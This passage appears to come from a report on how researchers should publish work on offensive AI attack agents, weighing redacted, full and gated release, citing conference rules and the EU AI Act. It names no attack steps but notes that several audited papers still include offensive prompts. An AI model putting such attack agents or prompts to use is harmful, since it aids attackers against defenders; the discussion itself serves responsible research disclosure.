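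The most cautious way to publish is to describe the design and results but leave out working code and prompts. The ACM CCS 2026 *Call for Papers* allows partial or redacted material if the authors justify it. Leaving material out makes the results harder for readers to verify and gives defenders less to practise with. The protection may also weaken over time, because a good coding model can help someone rebuild a program from a detailed description. Six of the audited papers leave out the full source code but include offensive prompts, so attackers still get part of the working material.

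The choice should depend on what a release would add to the tools criminals already have. Full release is easier to defend for an agent that repeats well-known attacks no better than existing tools, especially if the paper explains how to detect it. An agent that finds and exploits unknown flaws should have a gated release, at least until its builders know more about what it can do. When they are unsure, a gated release is the better first step because they can widen access later but cannot withdraw a public copy. Happe and colleagues also note that an open-source release might bring a research agent under the EU AI Act, which may be a legal reason for caution.

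USENIX reminds authors that the most ethical decision is sometimes not to do a study, or not to publish it once it is finished. But if a study of an attack agent goes unpublished, defenders learn nothing from it, and another team may release a similar agent with fewer precautions.
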